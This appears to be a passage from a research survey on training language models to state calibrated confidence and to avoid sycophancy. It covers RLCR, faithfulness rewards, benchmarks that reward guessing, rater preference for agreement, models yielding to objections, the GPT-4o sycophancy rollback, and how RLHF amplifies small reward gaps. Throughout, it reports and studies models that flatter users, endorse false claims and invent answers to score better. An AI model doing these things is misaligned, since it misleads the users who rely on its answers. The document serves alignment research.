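RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated calibration error (ECE) there. On other tasks, it left half as much ECE as training with the correctness reward did. The separate confidence model came fairly close to RLCR on ECE, but it requires training and running a second large model, and it was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones on the other tasks (AUROC 0.58, against 0.68 for RLCR). When the training task was mathematics instead, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from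 0.49 to 0.25 on other tasks.

Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the instruction to think about uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge, and they found that the model could express high confidence in several contradictory answers to the same question. Two later papers suggest obstacles in the training process, which the proof about the best possible policy doesn't cover. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that the updates that improve accuracy can conflict with those that improve calibration, and proposes optimising the two separately. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026)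 points out that in this kind of training a model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce, so a model that nearly always writes "95%" has little chance to learn from "30%", even if "30%" would have scored well.

A more basic restriction is that this training needs checkable answers. Damani and colleagues kept only the mathematics problems that had numerical answers, because errors by the automatic checker can destabilise training. A question about whether to leave a job has no answer key, and many ordinary replies mix a few checkable facts with advice. Calibration learned on trivia might carry over to such replies, but the tests outside the training tasks don't show whether it does, because they all used questions with answer keys.

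### Confidence that matches the model's own doubts

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, call a model faithful if its stated confidence matches how consistently it gives the same answer. A model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia in 19 of 20 attempts would be faithful if it stated 95% confidence. RLCR would push that figure towards zero because the answer is wrong.

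In their method, the model attaches a confidence to each sentence of its reply. Repeated sampling then gives an estimate of how consistent the model is about each sentence, and F is the share of sentences where the two figures are close. The model also predicts F for its own reply. Training strengthens the more faithful replies in each group of attempts as usual, but multiplies the part of the update due to faithfulness by

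1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted F − actual F)².

If the model predicts that 80% of its sentences are faithful when only 50% are, the multiplier is 1.91 instead of 2. This multiplier is the "metacognitive" part, and it applies only to replies that are more faithful than the group's average, so a model can't gain reward by accurately predicting that it will do badly.

Training on questions from only one of ten datasets raised faithfulness scores across the ten from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 is perfect faithfulness. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with prompts designed to help. With ordinary reinforcement learning, which lacks the metacognitive multiplier, Llama reached 0.77 and Qwen 0.51, so the multiplier added 0.07 for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen.

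The method still needs an answer key, because its reward also has terms for correctness and for calibration against the truth. The researchers included these terms because training for faithfulness alone can damage both. The method adds a check on whether the model's words match its own behaviour, which is useful when nobody can verify the answer at the time of use.

### Tests on which "I don't know" always loses

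Developers also choose between models by their scores on public benchmarks, and most benchmarks penalise doubt more severely than raters do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argued that grading answers only as right or wrong encourages models to invent things. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) developed the argument. If a right answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

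Ranking models by accuracy alone can favour one that makes far more errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, it scores −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might rank "I don't know" below a reply containing invented facts.

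Their proposal is to state the penalty in the question. If an error costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, a guess with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if p exceeds

t = L / (1 + L).

A penalty of 1 therefore means "answer if you are more than 50% sure", and a penalty of 9 raises the threshold to 90%. Kalai and colleagues tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

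They also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from using it. When the penalty was stated, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. For the zero penalty, they used a modified version that picked the better answer instead of abstaining.

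Good calibration doesn't by itself stop a model from inventing answers. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. RLCR favours guessing over abstaining, since an honest guess at 30% confidence earns 0.09 on average, while "I don't know" earns at most 0 if the checker marks it as incorrect. Whether a doubtful answer with low stated confidence is better than no answer depends on whether the reader pays attention to the stated confidence.

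### Deciding who should be given the caveat

A well-calibrated model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it if an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, because the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If an error loses nine times as many, the expected score is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, and the model should abstain, though its confidence and calibration are the same. Kalai and colleagues illustrate how errors differ in seriousness by contrasting an invented expansion of an acronym with a mistake about how much weight a lift can carry. They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. In most conversations, the seriousness of an error is therefore hidden context, and a proper scoring rule can't supply that information.

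Zhou and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different uses, with a stricter one for critical work than for entertainment. This would help when a developer knows what a product is for, but a general assistant may get the same question about a scan from a frightened patient and a busy radiologist. Suppose the model puts the chance that a shadow is harmless at 95%. The radiologist may want only the figure. The patient may need to hear that the shadow is probably harmless, and that the remaining doubt is a reason to keep the follow-up appointment. Hearing only "5% chance of something serious" could keep one patient awake at night and lead another to skip the appointment.

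Liu and colleagues treat confidence and wording as separate decisions. Training fixes the confidence for each sentence, then a second language model rewrites the reply with hedges that suit that confidence and the intended reader. Human judges preferred these rewrites to an earlier method's replies at least 95% of the time on measures such as helpfulness and fit to the context. A developer can change the audience without retraining the model, but someone still has to specify the audience and decide what it needs to know. Medical rubrics can spell out some of this in advance. The reader's preference is a poor substitute, because a frightened patient may well choose the reply that leaves out the 5%.

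## Agreeing with users who are right and users who are wrong

Users may also prefer a reply that shares the opinion they have just stated. Sycophancy means agreeing with, praising or yielding to users when they should be corrected or resisted. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy, even if the wording is identical. Early evidence that human preferences encourage sycophancy only partly separated it from justified agreement. A 2026 study that does separate them finds a smaller problem, which varies a great deal with the raters and with what the user has got wrong.

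### A preference for matching the user's views

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for the source of sycophancy by fitting a regression to 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. The regression gave one fixed weight to each of 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices from these features alone. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%.

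No feature had a large effect. The strongest raised a reply's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also helped a reply win.

Truthfulness and agreement have separate weights, so a reply that endorses a user's factual mistake scores higher for agreeing and lower for being false. This partly separates warranted agreement from sycophancy, but the agreement feature covers preferences as well as beliefs. The same weight therefore applies when a reply gives a vegetarian recipe to someone who asked for one, which is not sycophantic, and when it endorses a user's political opinion or false belief.

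In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and compared replies that agreed with the user, replies that only said the user was wrong, and replies that also explained why. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 ranked the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually ranked corrections with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still ranked the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

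The 95% figure comes from an uneven comparison between bare corrections written by people and agreeing replies that a related reward model picked as the best of 4,096 attempts. It shows how the Claude 2 reward model handles very persuasive falsehoods, which is useful because reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring replies. It doesn't show how often ordinary agreement outscores ordinary correction. The model also seems to have had some relevant information that it wasn't using, because it selected truthful replies more often when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation.

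Crowdworkers also compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect ignorance more than a taste for flattery. Better-informed raters would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they might not help when the reply flatters the rater.

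### Sorting claims before counting agreement

In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judge the user's claim before judging the reply. Their grader, a language model with detailed instructions, gives each claim one of seven validity labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Accurate and well supported | The Earth orbits the Sun |
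| Partially valid | True in part, but missing an important qualification | Cutting all carbs is the healthiest diet |
| Invalid | Evidence refutes it | The Great Wall is visible from space |
| Unsupported | Evidence could settle it, but doesn't back it up | Turmeric cures arthritis |
| Contested | Experts disagree, with evidence on both sides | Remote work is more productive |
| Religious or value-based | Rests on faith or moral values | Eating animals is wrong |
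| Unverifiable | Concerns the user's own experience | My boss yelled at me today |

The grader then classifies the reply to each claim as one of seven types, ordered by agreeability from 0 to 6: strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission (leaving out a relevant concern), implicit validation and explicit validation. The two labels together determine a flag for inappropriate agreement, which means failing to challenge a claim that warrants correction. A separate flag marks inappropriate pushback, such as strongly challenging a valid claim.

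One of the paper's examples shows why the claims need separate treatment. A user's landlord ignored black mould for six months, the user's daughter developed breathing problems, and the user now plans to wreck the landlord's ratings from multiple accounts. A good reply can sympathise fully with the anger and still say that fake reviews are a bad idea. A measure that only counted supportive language would penalise the sympathy.

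The researchers twice checked the grader's flags against human labels. Three of them labelled 299 replies and settled their labels after discussing the conflicting cases, and the grader matched the majority on 275 (91.97%). It matched 92.9% of 99 further examples with labels that five experts had agreed on. In all 24 errors in the larger check, the grader flagged a reply that most of the humans considered acceptable, so about 15% of its flags were wrong by the human standard.

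The study's main results, however, use the less reliable agreeability scale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had three language models grade the same 14,201 pairs. Any two models' grades matched on which reply was more agreeable, or on a tie, in only 54% to 61% of cases. In every dataset, all three models graded preferred replies as more agreeable on average, so the direction of the overall result is fairly reliable, but small differences within it are not.

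### How much raters reward agreement

The team graded 41,783 cases from three datasets: HH-RLHF, votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), and Community Alignment, in which raters in five countries chose among four replies at a time. To compare the datasets, the researchers split the four-way choices into pairs. The gap is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

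| Dataset | Gap | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% |

The gaps understate the preference because they include pairs that tied on agreeability. Among pairs in which agreeability differed, the more agreeable reply won 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 56% that Sharma and colleagues found for their strongest features, though the two studies measure different things.

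Splitting the pairs by the validity and subject of the claim gives a less uniform picture.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
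| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, raters rewarded agreement much more when the user was right than when the user had made an invalid moral claim. Good raters should behave this way, except that the HH-RLHF raters still slightly favored agreement with the invalid claims. Chatbot Arena shows the opposite pattern, with raters favoring agreement most when the user had made an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to those claims.

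Some of these differences may be noise. The researchers report any slice with more than 100 comparisons, and at that size, with half the pairs tied, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The Arena gap of +23.4% would exceed that margin, but the −2.3% would not. The datasets also differ in which replies were compared and who chose between them. An Arena voter is usually the person who made the claim, and someone who has just described a quarrel with their sister has a stake in whether the reply takes their side.

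The gap also varied with how open the user seemed to criticism. On valid claims in Chatbot Arena, it was +21.8% when the user seemed defensive and +13.4% when they invited criticism. On invalid claims, it was −3.5% when the user invited criticism, so those voters slightly preferred to be challenged.

The yes-or-no flags measure sycophancy more directly. When only one reply in a pair agreed inappropriately, raters chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters who consistently valued correction would have chosen it much less than half the time, so by this measure the labels in the first two datasets are mildly biased. The grader may account for part of that bias, because it flagged some replies as sycophantic that people found acceptable. The comparison also doesn't adjust for other ways the agreeing reply may have been better.

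Raters disliked unwarranted contradiction at least as much as sycophancy. When only one of two Arena replies pushed back inappropriately, voters rejected it 74% of the time. A developer who rewards disagreement to counter sycophancy would therefore add behavior that raters have good reason to dislike.

### Learning the wrong lesson from good labels

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may be right to prefer agreement, but the reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general. This happens in the same way as in the hedging example. Suppose that 80% of users' claims are right, and that raters prefer the agreeing reply 60% of the time when the user is right and 40% of the time when the user is wrong. The agreeing reply then wins 56% of all comparisons, so a reward model with a single weight for agreement would favour it even when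 the user is wrong and these raters usually prefer a correction.

A reward model that can distinguish true claims from false ones can learn to score agreement by whether the user is right. Otherwise, agreement itself is the best cue it has. This suggests that the general link between agreement and reward should do the most harm on difficult questions, where the model is least able to judge the user's claim. The Claude 2 reward model's results on hard misconceptions fit this prediction, though the raters also found those misconceptions harder.

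Whether this happens with the three datasets is an open question, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these labels. Their training experiment used judges' rubrics instead, and their third study added user profiles to the prompt. They recommend checking the mix of claims before training and giving more weight to cases where correction is needed. In the invented example, an equal mix of right and wrong claims would bring the single weight to zero. Reweighting would help less with the invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where giving the votes more weight would strengthen the preference for agreement, so those cases need different raters or instructions.

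### Comfort, vagueness and the user's side of the story

Many sycophantic replies never endorse a checkable claim. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines social sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's face, the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image a person wants to keep up in front of others. A reply can protect face by validating the user's feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, or accepting a questionable premise.

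Among replies to 1,445 requests for advice in three preference datasets, validation appeared in 38% of preferred replies and 33% of rejected ones, and indirectness in 58% and 54%. Acceptance of the user's framing differed little, at 18% and 19%. In a sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, validation appeared in 5% of preferred replies and 4% of rejected ones, and indirectness in 47% and 41%. Acceptance of the user's framing again differed little.

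Cheng and colleagues conclude that preference data reward social sycophancy. The differences are real but small, and the comparison doesn't show that the validation was excessive. For example, someone asking how to make friends after having a baby may well deserve a sympathetic first sentence. The finding about indirectness also need not conflict with raters' dislike of hedging, because a reply can avoid telling someone what to do without expressing doubt about the facts.

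The difference between the models' behaviour and people's was much larger. On a broader set of advice questions, 11 models validated the user in 72% of replies on average, while people did so in 22%. Either training turned a small preference into a much larger one, or much of the validation came from a source other than these labels.

One test avoids having to decide how much comfort is appropriate. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, all of them posts where readers had sided with the poster. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and the models judged both versions. On average, the models told both parties they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5 and 68% for Llama-3-8B. If the rewriting preserved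 the facts, at least one of the two verdicts in these cases must be wrong under any moral standard.

Simple instructions didn't fix the problem. Models told to be less validating dropped validation even where it was appropriate. Adding "when it is appropriate to do so" made them apply the instruction to nearly every prompt or to almost none. Training with DPO worked better. In each training pair, the validating reply won if people had validated that user and lost if they hadn't. On new advice questions, Llama-3-8B went from validating users 59 points more often than people did to 12 points less often. People had validated only about a fifth of the users, so most of the pairs probably trained the model to validate less.

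Users' own ratings are an especially poor guide in personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran preregistered studies with 1,604 participants, reported in the preprint of *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (published in *Science* in 2026) and summarised in *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025). People who received sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet rated the sycophantic assistant higher on satisfaction and trust.

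If those ratings became preference labels, the labels would be biased, and giving the reward model more information about the user wouldn't help. Some of the harm also falls on the other person in the quarrel, who doesn't get to rate the advice. It might help to have someone outside the conflict judge the advice, or to ask the user again a month later.

### Giving way to an objection

Users can also pressure a model after it has answered. Sharma and colleagues tested several assistants in 2023 and found that Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions after the user said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" But sometimes the user is right, and the model should change its answer.

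In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) distinguish progressive sycophancy, in which a model changes a wrong answer to a right one after an objection, from regressive sycophancy, in which it changes a right answer to a wrong one. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, using four levels of objection that each added an element to the last: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a supporting argument and an invented citation. The models showed progressive sycophancy in 43.52% of cases and regressive sycophancy in 14.66%, for a total of 58.19%.

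So about three-quarters of the changes that the headline figure counts as sycophancy were corrections. *FIGS* (2026), which presents a rival test, criticizes the use of one label for both warranted and unwarranted changes. To see how misleading the combined rate can be, suppose that a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, and that each objection supplies the right answer if the model was wrong and a wrong answer if it was right.

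| Model's behaviour | Progressive changes | Regressive changes | Combined rate | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 |
| Always changes its answer | 40 | 60 | 100% | 40 |
| Changes only wrong answers | 40 | 0 | 40% | 100 |

The combined rate makes a model that never changes its answer look best. The progressive rate alone can't distinguish a model that changes its answer only when the user is right from one that always defers to the user. Judging a model requires both rates and the number of answers that were initially right, because only those can change from right to wrong.

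A model can still make a progressive change for a poor reason. If it abandons a wrong answer merely because someone contradicted it, it is lucky, and would probably abandon a right one too. In SycEval, plain contradictions produced the most progressive changes and invented citations the most regressive ones. Giving way to a citation may be closer to gullibility than to people-pleasing, because a genuine citation would be a good reason to reconsider. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which examines where in training sycophancy emerges, uses invented support for both right and wrong suggestions, so a model can tell them apart only by relying on its own knowledge.

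The wording of an objection also affects the results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audited SycEval, which had reported a difference between objections made during a conversation and objections stated in advance. Most of that difference came from whether the objection named a specific answer. According to the audit, such details can affect which model looks more sycophantic, although the models it tested gave in to objections of every strength.

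Newer models are much better at resisting false claims. Celebi and colleagues added a confident wrong answer from a supposed expert to each of 1,302 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 adopted the wrong answer 80% of the time and GPT-5 only 4% of the time. But the supposed expert was always wrong, so a model that ignored every user would have scored perfectly. Sinha's *SycoBench-600* instead measures correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones.

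### Training a model to stand firm, and to change its mind

Training a model only to resist persuasion can make it stubborn, and a stubborn model would do well on a test that measures only resistance. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) compared this approach with training models both to resist and to accept persuasion.

They built their preference data from arguments between two small language models about trivia questions. One model tries to persuade, using logic, emotion or claims of credibility, and the other has instructions either to accept or to resist. At each turn the program generates several alternative replies, each of which starts its own branch of the conversation. A reply's score is

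s(y) = c(y) + the sum of the scores of the replies that follow directly from it,

where c(y) is 1 if reply y gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply that only says "I disagree" can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later. Comparing two replies to the same turn gives a preference pair. In some pairs the winner resists a wrong suggestion, and in others it accepts a right one.

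Pairs that rewarded resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some to make the numbers equal. Always resisting or always accepting then fits only half the pairs, so a model gains little from either. The researchers fine-tuned on the winning replies and then used DPO, a method they call persuasion-balanced training.

The test used new trivia conversations. In half of them, the model's answer was right and the user suggested a wrong one. In the other half, the model's answer was wrong and the user suggested the right one.

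| Model and training | Right after a wrong suggestion | Right after a correct suggestion | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 25.3% | 65.6% | 45.4% |
| Mistral-7B, resistance only | 64.7% | 22.4% | 43.6% |
| Mistral-7B, balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |
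| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, resistance only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

"Untrained" means without any persuasion training. Resistance-only training made both small models much more resistant, but they lost about two-thirds of their ability to accept a correction, and their overall accuracy fell. Balanced training kept most or all of their ability to accept a correction and more than doubled their accuracy after a wrong suggestion.

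Resistance-only training didn't even make the largest model better at resisting, and in some runs the model learned to refuse to answer at all. When the researchers asked it ordinary trivia questions and then said "I don't think so. Are you sure?", its accuracy barely moved, from 43.9% to 43.5%. The untrained model fell from 73.1% to 40.1%. The small change in accuracy doesn't show that resistance training worked, because the model answered badly from the start. The model with balanced training began at 73.2% and ended at 73.4%.

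A developer who tested only for resistance to false claims would also have chosen the wrong method. On a separate test of misinformation, the largest model adopted false claims 60.8% of the time before training, 15.1% after resistance-only training and 22.7% after balanced training. Resistance-only training gave the best result on this test, but it produced a model that can hardly be corrected. *ELEPHANT*'s experiment with validation had a similar weakness: training reduced the unwanted behaviour but overshot the human rate on ordinary questions. A later paper on scientific questions, *Sycophancy under Pressure* (2025), aims to improve factual robustness without making models less adaptable.

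Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the balanced version of Llama-3.1-8B decides when to change its answer. They could predict with 96% accuracy whether it would switch, using the probabilities it gave to the original and suggested answers. How confident either speaker sounded made no significant difference. The model had apparently learned to compare the two answers and choose the more plausible one. This is a good rule for trivia, where the model often recognises a right answer that it failed to produce.

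The same rule could work badly when the user has information the model lacks. Someone who reports that a shop closed last week, or that their doctor changed a prescription this morning, may be correcting the model with a statement it rates as unlikely. The experiments didn't test how the trained models respond to such corrections, because every question had a settled answer in a reference set.

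## How training can enlarge a small preference for agreement

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Raters in the preference datasets only mildly preferred agreement, so something in training must be able to turn a mild preference into conspicuous behaviour. A 2026 theorem gives the conditions under which this happens. However, studies that test models after each stage of training suggest that much of the sycophancy may already be present before preference training begins.

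### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

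A small calculation shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward puts a sycophantic reply 0.3 points below an honest one, and the ratings put it 0.5 points above. If the ratings carry a fifth of the total weight, the sycophantic reply comes out behind:

0.8 × (−0.3) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.14.

If they carry half the weight, it is 0.10 ahead. Neither signal has changed, but training now pushes in the opposite direction. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights.

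OpenAI's offline evaluations mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch the model based on the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test had much the same weakness as the new reward, because both relied on what users liked at the time.

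The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised there to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The company also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

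The incident is only suggestive evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, several things changed at once, and neither account reports the result of removing only the ratings.

### What optimisation does to a small gap in reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, take the reward as given and ask what happens when a policy is free to pursue it. Their policy maximises

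average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model),

where KL is the KL divergence between the two. A larger β means stronger optimisation, so this β is the inverse of the one in the InstructGPT formula, which set the price of drifting away from the start.

The best policy has a simple form. If π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, the new probability is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(βr(x, y)) / Z(x).

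Z(x) is the starting model's average of e^(βr), which makes the probabilities sum to 1. For any policy π, the objective equals (1/β) × [ln Z(x) − KL(π, π*)]. A KL divergence is never negative, so π does best by matching π*. Training therefore reweights the replies that the starting model already gives, with weights that grow exponentially with the score.

Now take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let A be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. The new policy's agreement rate is the starting model's average of A·e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old rate leaves

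change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's replies. This is the covariance theorem. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to have larger weights.

The result is easier to use when expressed in odds. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among agreeing replies and m₀ the average among the others. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀. If every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points more than every correcting one, the multiplier is e^(0.2β), and the agreement rate changes as follows.

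| Agreement rate before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 45% | 64% | 83% | 97% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 5% | 13% | 53% |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.2-point gap means that raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. When only one of two replies agreed inappropriately, Chatbot Arena voters chose it about that often. The reward model in the example reproduces the raters' odds exactly. The enlargement happens because a policy trained to increase reward still gets more of it by agreeing more than 55% of the time.

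The effect also depends on p, the rate of sycophantic replies before training. Shapira and colleagues note that it nearly vanishes when the starting model is confident regardless of what the user believes, because the change is proportional to p(1 − p). The bottom row of the table shows this at β = 5, but stronger optimisation can still amplify the few sycophantic replies that a 2% starting rate provides. At β = 20, they make up more than half of the policy's output.

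The theorem describes an ideal policy that can assign any probability to any reply. Real training only approximates that policy, so the table shows the direction in which the reward pushes a model but can't be used to predict exactly how a given model will behave after training.

### From raters' choices to the gap

For weak optimisation, the change in agreement is approximately

β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting).

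With a 40% starting rate and β = 1, the estimated rise is 0.048, close to the true rise of 0.049. The direction of the change therefore depends on the sign of the gap in average reward, which Shapira and colleagues call the mean-gap condition.

They then trace the gap back to the labels, using the average log odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply across all pairs in which one reply agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the gap in mean reward. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is still positive as long as the average is positive and large enough compared with the fitting error.

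Averaging log odds isn't the same as counting wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing replies beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obnoxious that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing replies win 54% of these comparisons overall. The average log odds are nevertheless

0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) = −0.09,

so the mean-gap condition predicts that agreement will fall. It does fall, but only when optimisation is extremely weak. At β = 1, m₁/m₀ is already 1.35, and a 40% agreement rate rises to 47%. The policy simply stops giving the obnoxious replies and keeps the ones that raters like. A developer who checked only average scores would conclude that this reward model discouraged sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues give a similar warning about the other end of the distribution, where a few replies with very high scores can decide the outcome once optimisation is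 strong.

Some raters may prefer agreement with a falsehood because they like a supportive reply even when they don't share the belief, and others because they hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because that person always shares the belief in question. If they are right, this would help explain why adding ChatGPT's thumbs ratings did harm, since those ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts.

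### Looking for the gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often the gap occurs, using prompts in which a user suggested an answer or challenged the model's own. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with three public reward models. These models had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were trained on human comparisons. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

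So the reward favoured correction on most prompts, and even the 30–40% may overstate the problem. The researchers acknowledge that the two instructions also produce different styles, and that a reward model may score an encouraging tone highly regardless of the content. Also, not every suggestion was false. In one of the published prompt types, the user proposes the correct answer, and in one printed example, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

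They next tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They used best-of-N selection, which samples N replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Some relationship was almost inevitable because the same reward model both measured the gap and picked the replies. The result is still informative because the replies came from a different language model, with no instruction to agree or correct. The researchers also found that a fine-tuned Llama 3 model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

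### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction that changes as little as possible. Among all policies that agree with a false claim no more often than the starting model did, they find the one closest to the ordinary RLHF result. One can reach it by training on the adjusted reward

r(x, y) − λ · A(x, y) · F(x),

where F(x) is 1 if the user's stance is false and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty is

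λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀),

or zero if that is negative. In the example with the 0.2-point gap, λ is exactly 0.2 and the agreement rate stays at 40%.

As written, the penalty doesn't apply to warranted agreement, because F(x) switches it off whenever the user is right. But somebody has to supply F(x) during training. The researchers discuss several ways to detect agreement, such as a language-model judge or a small classifier, and warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. An agreement detector can't supply F(x), because it detects only whether the reply sides with the user, not whether the user is right. A developer who can't tell which claims are false must either leave agreement with some of them unpenalised or penalise agreement with true claims as well.

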